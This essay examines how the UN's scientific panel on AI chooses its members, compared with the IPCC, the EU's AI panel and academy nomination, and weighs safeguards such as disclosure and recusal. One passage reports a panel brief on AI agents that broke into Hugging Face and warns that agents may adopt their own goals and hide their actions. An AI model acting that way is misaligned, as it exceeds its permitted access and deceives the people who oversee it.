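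The United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration, a non-binding statement from the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary arrangements while opposing formal global governance. If so, American officials care more about what a panel might lead to than about who chose its members. One administration's behaviour doesn't tell us much about the other 192 member states, and a role in selection would probably matter more to a government that was still undecided.

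### How governments received the preliminary report

When the preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, Guterres said it was going to every government that morning and told them, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Five days later, the panel presented it in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

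The organisers gave the report a prominent place. Ressa told delegates they would find a copy on their chairs, and Guterres based part of his opening speech on three of its warnings, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of a shared truth (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the session). But Guterres chose the panel's members, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence that governments accept their work.

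Governments' reactions were more varied. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, the White House adviser Katie Strickland, emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

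In China, China Daily (2026) presented the report as a shared evidence base for member states. In *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), Fudan University said the participation of the two Chinese members reflected China's "active engagement" in UN work on AI and made the assessment more comprehensive from the global south's perspective. It also noted that the report recognises the importance of open models from Chinese developers. National members are supposed to help a report at home in this way, although a university's commentary is not a government decision.

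It is harder to tell whether the report affected what governments discussed. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. After the meeting, the dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises them:

- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity;
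- the divides in computing power, data and skills;
- human rights, especially the protection of children;
- the need for international cooperation.

All four subjects appear in the preliminary report, but the summary mentions neither the report nor its central warning. The list also resembles what governments already wanted. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The ambassadors might therefore have written much the same list without the panel.

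There is some evidence that the report had more effect than this. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private meeting of policy specialists held on 23 July. Participants thought the report had given the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity-building into safety and security. They also thought views of AI's risks were converging, partly because of the UN panel's report and the Safety Report. Others at the meeting found the Geneva discussions abstract. Tanner and colleagues don't identify who said what.

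Acceptance is more convincing evidence when a government dislikes the finding. A developing country that quotes the panel on the AI divide when it asks for funding already held that view. It would mean more if the US government accepted the panel's warnings about the concentration of computing power, or if a government that monitors its citizens accepted a critical passage on surveillance. Governments will have a chance to accept such findings at the next dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, because the panel's first full annual report is due by then.

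### Choosing the experts or approving the text?

The IPCC's record can't show whether state selection makes governments accept the findings, because governments both nominate its authors and approve its summaries. The table shows how the main panels combine these two powers.

| Panel | Governments' part in choosing people | Governments' part in approving the text |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC and IPBES | Nominate authors and elect the committees that select them | Approve summaries line by line |
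| UNSCEAR | Each member state names its own scientists | None separately, but those scientists approve the reports |
| Safety Report | Nominate advisers, but not writers | None |
| UN panel | Can nominate candidates, and vote on the slate | None |

Approving a report probably commits a government to its findings more than nominating an expert does. Suppose Dr Banda's ministry nominates her to a panel that criticises the way police use speech recognition to monitor phone calls. The minister can say that he admired her research but had no idea what the panel would write. If his delegate had agreed to the criticism, he would find it much harder to call it biased. Delegates who negotiate a text also have to read it closely and consult their colleagues at home, so more officials know what it contains.

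Even when governments approve findings, they may not support them later. In October 2018, the IPCC's member governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of global warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, four of those governments, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait, blocked a text that would have "welcomed" the report. Their approval made it awkward to dispute the science directly but did not oblige them to support the report when it became politically inconvenient.

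The UN panel's co-chairs think approval would have done more harm than good. At the launch on 1 July, a journalist asked whether the panel could achieve much without making recommendations. Bengio replied that truth "gets distorted" when it mixes with preferences, and mentioned the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary, according to the United Nations transcript. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa said the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it avoided policy prescriptions. Neither attributed its acceptability to states' role in selecting the members.

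The panel asks its own members to approve the text. Bengio told the Assembly in June that each member could review the whole report before publication and have any disagreement stated at the end, and that none had needed to. The Americans, the Chinese and the Russian on the panel therefore let the report go out without a recorded objection. But they serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not bind their governments.

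### What comparison would isolate the effect?

The panels in the table differ in too many ways to compare directly. They cover different subjects, and none combines line-by-line approval with authors chosen without government involvement. Comparing countries within one panel is more promising, but countries with many authors usually also have more scientists and better-staffed ministries, so they might use the reports more even if they had fewer authors.

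To allow for this, researchers could, for example, count the countries that cite the UN panel in a national AI policy within two years, and also count how many cited an earlier UN report on AI written by people from a different set of countries.

| | Cited the earlier report | Cited the UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| 37 countries with a member of the UN panel | 17 (46%) | 18 (49%) |
| 156 countries without one | 28 (18%) | 31 (20%) |

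Countries with a member on the UN panel are more than twice as likely to cite it as countries without one, but almost all of that gap reflects differences that existed before anyone joined. The gap was already about 28 percentage points for the earlier report and has grown by only about one point since.

This would measure the effect of having a national on the panel, which is different from the effect of having *chosen* one. To separate the two, researchers would need to know which members governments nominated. They could then compare countries whose nominees won seats with countries whose citizens got in by applying on their own. The reviewers' assessments would also help, because a country whose best candidate narrowly missed selection is probably quite similar to one whose candidate narrowly succeeded. A later difference in how those countries use the report would be more informative.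 Either comparison would require the UN to share its records confidentially.

An experiment could separate the effect of selection from that of approval. Researchers would show officials from many countries the same one-page summary of findings on AI. They would tell each official, at random, that governments had helped to choose the experts, had approved the wording, had done both or had done neither. Officials would then rate how accurate the findings were and say whether they would cite them in advice to a minister. Suppose that 40 per cent would cite the summary with no government role, 44 per cent with selection alone, 55 per cent with approval alone and 58 per cent with both. Approval would then add about 15 percentage points and selection only three or four.

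With 200 officials in each group, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the study would need several thousand people to detect an effect that small. Running the same experiment on scientists and the public would show whether government involvement makes them trust the findings less. The answers would still be about a hypothetical panel, and an official who says she would cite a report may behave differently when its findings embarrass her minister.

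## What other ways of choosing experts, and what safeguards, are available?

Taking the choice of a panel's members away from governments gives more power to someone else. The chair of the Safety Report appoints its writers. Other AI bodies have given the choice to a regulator or the UN Secretary-General, and science academies have their own way of finding experts for international studies.

### The European Commission chooses its own advisers

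The European Union has a scientific panel of 60 experts to help it enforce the AI Act, its main law on AI. The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. It can also alert the AI Office to serious risks. It is therefore much more closely tied to regulation than the UN panel or the Safety Report.

Governments have little part in choosing the experts on the EU's AI scientific panel. Candidates answered an open call in June 2025. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience and independence from AI companies. The Commission then selected and appointed the members. According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), it also decides how many experts to appoint, up to 60, after consulting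 a board of member states' representatives. Terms last 24 months and are renewable.

Nationality still matters a lot in the European Commission's (2025) call, which reserved at least four fifths of the places for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each EU country would have between one and three nationals on the panel. The upper limit is 5 per cent of the 60 places, the same share as the UN panel's limit of two in 40. When candidates were equally qualified, the Commission preferred the under-represented gender, which is a clearer rule than any the UN has published for weighing one factor against another.

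According to the European Commission's list of members, all 27 EU countries have a national on the panel, and seven have reached the limit of three (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden). Eleven members come from outside the reserved group, one fewer than the maximum. They include two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one Chinese researcher.

Guaranteeing each country a place risks leaving little choice among candidates, as happened at IPBES when Eastern Europe nominated six people for five seats. Malta and Luxembourg probably had far fewer strong candidates than Germany did. But the guarantee may make it easier for governments to accept a panel they didn't choose. The UN can't guarantee every country a place because it has 193 member states and only 40 seats on its panel.

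The Commission gains the influence that governments give up, because it picks the people who advise it on enforcement and decides whether they get a second term. An expert who thinks the AI Office has been too lenient with a company might therefore soften her criticism as her first term nears its end. She would then be deferring to the Commission instead of a state, which the national quotas don't prevent.

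The EU is stricter than the UN about experts' ties to companies. Its experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The UN panel has seven company employees. The EU's rule avoids a conflict of interest but excludes people with current inside knowledge, which is why the Oxford proposal paired a similar ban with a separate industry council.

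### The Secretary-General's advisory body

António Guterres had more freedom to choose the members of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group he convened in 2023 to advise him on international governance, because states did not vote on them. The group finished its work in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which proposed both the UN panel and the Global Dialogue.

An official can reasonably choose his own temporary advisers, but this method is harder to justify for a standing panel whose reports go to every government. The General Assembly did not give Guterres the same freedom again. It let him draw up the list for the UN panel, but it imposed the nationality cap and kept the final vote.

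When a Secretary-General chooses the experts, his staff gain influence too, because he can't read thousands of applications. But the experts he chooses are not necessarily loyal to him. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, served on the advisory body and later co-wrote a sharp critique of the panel it had recommended. She and her colleagues want a clear separation between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which the UN's technology office coordinates. This is only one case, and the advisory body's members may have served too briefly to develop much loyalty.

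### Could science academies nominate the experts?

National science academies could also nominate experts. According to its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, the InterAcademy Partnership asks all its member academies of science, medicine and engineering to nominate candidates for its study panels. An AI panel could do the same and leave selection to a committee of scientists.

Letting academies nominate experts would appeal to anyone worried about expertise, because academies are better placed than most ministries to judge research. It would also give more influence to established scientists. Academies usually elect their own members, often late in their careers, while many people who understand the newest AI systems are young or work for companies. Academies can nominate non-members, but they may not know whom to nominate.

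Academies are also not always independent of the state. If the Chinese Academy of Sciences, rather than a ministry, nominated experts, for example, the Chinese state would still be making the decision. In other countries an academy may depend on the government for most of its budget.

Dr Banda, whose ministry vets her applications, might do better or worse under this system. Her country's academy could nominate her without the ministry's approval if it had its own money and knew her work, but it might overlook her if it had no members in computer science. The UN's open call let her put her own name forward. A panel could combine the two methods by accepting academies' nominations alongside open applications. It could also limit the share of places for government nominees, whereas IPBES limits non-government nominees to a fifth of the places.

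Even the InterAcademy Partnership does not treat academy nomination as a complete solution. It warns that allegations of bias or conflicts of interest can undermine a report, no matter how competent the panel is.

Some experts will probably be chosen under almost any method. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's panel, although a different institution selected him for each. But he is the only person on both the UN and EU panels, so who does the choosing seems to matter more for less prominent experts.

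### What could the UN add to its present method?

The UN could also keep its present method and add safeguards. The table shows how six of them would affect the three worries: that members will be loyal to their governments, that the panel will lose expertise, and that governments will reject its findings.

| Safeguard | Loyalty to governments | Expertise | Acceptance by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
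| Naming each member's nominator | Makes patterns easier to find | Little effect | Lets researchers test whether nominating matters |
| Publishing criteria and scores | Little effect | Shows what balance costs | Answers complaints about secrecy |
| Public declarations of interest | Reveal jobs and grants, but not opinions | May deter some candidates | Probably help |
| A conflict committee with recusal rules | Keeps members away from some passages | May exclude the best-informed person | Probably helps |
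| Staggered terms | Little effect if members can serve again | Keep experienced members | Mean more frequent votes |
| Objections to individuals | Can expose close ties to a state | Can remove weak candidates | Give states a hearing, but could become a veto |

Publishing who nominated each expert would be the easiest of these safeguards. The UK government already lists the Safety Report's advisers by the country or organisation that nominated them. The UN does not, so it was left to Ukraine, a critic, to identify Russia's nominee. The main drawback is that readers may treat a nominee as her government's spokesperson, even if she would have won a seat without its support.

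Publishing scores would help most with the dispute over geographic balance. Suppose reviewers scored every applicant's expertise out of 100, and the 40 highest scorers averaged 91 while the 40 people chosen averaged 88. Taking all other considerations into account would then have lowered the panel's average expertise, as the reviewers measured it, by three points.

The UN could report those averages without publishing anyone's individual score. More detailed figures could identify people, since a small country might have had only one applicant. Reviewers who expected outsiders to study the scores might also favour things that are easy to count, such as citations, over knowledge of how hospitals or courts use AI.

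### Who should see members' interests?

Members of the UN panel already have to disclose their interests, but the public can't see the disclosures. In their July 2026 critique, Tucker and colleagues, including Dignum, compared this with practice at the World Health Organization, the IPCC and the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU. The table adds the EU's AI panel.

| Body | What happens to experts' declarations |
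|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search a database of individual forms |
| EU scientific panel on AI | The Commission publishes them with members' biographies |
| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | They stay confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |
| UN panel on AI | The UN does not publish them |

Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open approach, with itemised declarations for each member, arguing that it suits a panel that itself warns about the concentration of power in AI. Bengio is a member of two panels, and the Commission publishes his declaration of interests while the UN does not.

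A biography is a poor substitute for a declaration of interests. The United Nations page on members identifies Bengio as co-president of LawZero and founder of Mila, two AI research organisations, but does not name their funders. A declaration could also cover shares, consulting work and grants.

Publishing disclosures would discourage some good candidates from applying, because they might have to reveal a consulting client or a family member's job. It could also get a scientist who receives money from a foreign foundation into trouble in a country that distrusts such groups. The IPCC's confidential review avoids most of these problems, but the public has to trust the reviewers.

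The issue became more pressing on 21 September 2026, when the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, a short report on a single topic. The brief was about AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), repeated that members serve in a personal capacity but did not mention their interests.

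Four days later, the British newspaper article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI companies the panel had assessed.

That word could mean that members declared these ties properly and stayed out of the relevant work, or that nobody managed the ties at all. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (2024) makes a similar distinction. It says that identifying a potential conflict does not automatically mean that one exists, and that disclosure is meant to let someone evaluate the particular case. The UN does not appear to have published members' declarations since September, or explained how it handled the ties.

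The brief shows no obvious favouritism towards AI companies. In it, the panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. But a conflict of interest can make someone too harsh as well as too lenient. A member with ties to a funder of Anthropic, for instance, might have a reason to criticise OpenAI. Readers can't check for either kind of bias unless they know what ties each member had and who wrote the brief.

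### When should a member step aside?

Disclosure only makes a conflict known, so Tucker and colleagues also want a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal, where a member steps aside from work that her interests might affect.

Suppose Dr Banda has a seat on the panel and a research grant from a company that sells speech recognition. She declares the grant, and the committee decides that two colleagues should write the passage on how accurate these systems are instead of her. If neither knows the subject well, the passage may be worse, so the committee could let her answer their questions and check facts without deciding what the passage concludes.

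Recusal works better for ties to companies than for ties to states. A brief on one company directly affects only a few members, but a passage on police surveillance could affect almost every member's government. If members had to step aside whenever a finding might embarrass their own country, often nobody would be left to write it. A more workable rule would require recusal only from members with an official role in the policy under discussion. Under that rule, Andrei Neznamov, who co-wrote Russia's AI strategy, might stay out of a passage assessing that strategy.

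The UN panel would also have to decide who sits on the committee. Oweke points out that governments set the conflict-of-interest rules for the IPCC and IPBES, whereas the AI panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write its procedures. This keeps governments out, but the panel's leaders then make the rules that apply to them. Outside members, perhaps nominated by science academies, would make the committee more credible. They would need time to review 40 sets of declarations, and thematic briefs may leave them very little.

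Tucker and colleagues also recommend publishing records of the panel's deliberations. They criticise the preliminary report for presenting a smooth consensus when one would expect 40 experts from different fields to disagree. Records would help outsiders see whether members defend their governments, but governments could also use them to monitor members. A scientist who depends on the state for her job may speak less freely if officials can read what she said. Publishing the competing arguments without names would protect her, although outsiders could no longer connect an argument to a member's nationality or nominator.

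### Terms and objections

All 40 seats will fall vacant together in February 2029. To prevent this from happening again, the Assembly could give 13 members of the next panel one-year terms, 13 two-year terms and 14 three-year terms, perhaps by drawing lots. Everyone appointed afterwards would serve three years, so about a third of the seats would open each year and most of the panel would always have some experience.

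Smaller slates would give states more control over individual appointments. A government that objected to one person would have to vote against 12 or 13 others instead of 39. But the Assembly would vote every year, and the United States or any other critic could use each vote to attack the panel. Regions and disciplines would also be harder to balance within a group of 13, so the Secretary-General would need to consider the panel as a whole.

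Staggered terms do not make members more independent if they can serve again. With a single term, perhaps of four or five years, members would not need to please anyone to be reappointed. However, the panel would lose good people sooner than necessary, and a member could still hope for another job from her government.

States also need a way to object to one candidate without rejecting everyone else. The UN could publish the proposed names 30 days before the vote instead of eight, and accept written objections about a person's qualifications or interests. The conflict committee would examine each objection and publish its reasons. The Secretary-General could then keep the name or replace it.

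Limiting the permitted grounds for objections would make it harder to oppose a scientist simply because of her nationality. A hostile government could still find a respectable pretext, and a public accusation could damage a candidate's reputation even if the committee rejected it. The Secretary-General should therefore probably keep the final decision, since a veto would let any state exclude its rivals' scientists.

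### Money and the secretariat

The way the UN chooses members doesn't directly affect who pays for their work or helps write it up. Tucker and colleagues want the panel's donors to pay into a common pool so that no single government's money supports a particular report. (They disclosed that their laboratory has EU grants, and the editor of the website that published their critique disclosed that the site has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors.) Donors might give less if they couldn't choose what they paid for. UNSCEAR gets its money from the UN's regular budget, as Velasco and colleagues note, but a UN hiring freeze has left it short of staff.

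The UN panel already has some of the separation from its secretariat that Tucker and colleagues want. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed three people who helped with editing and drafting. They work for the United Nations University, a UN research body, but answer to the panel on content. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO and the human rights office, but the panel did not describe a similar arrangement for them.

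A fully independent secretariat would cost more and might know less about how the UN works. It would also reduce the influence of the UN's technology office. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give that office the secretariat and wanted to use experts from across the UN instead.
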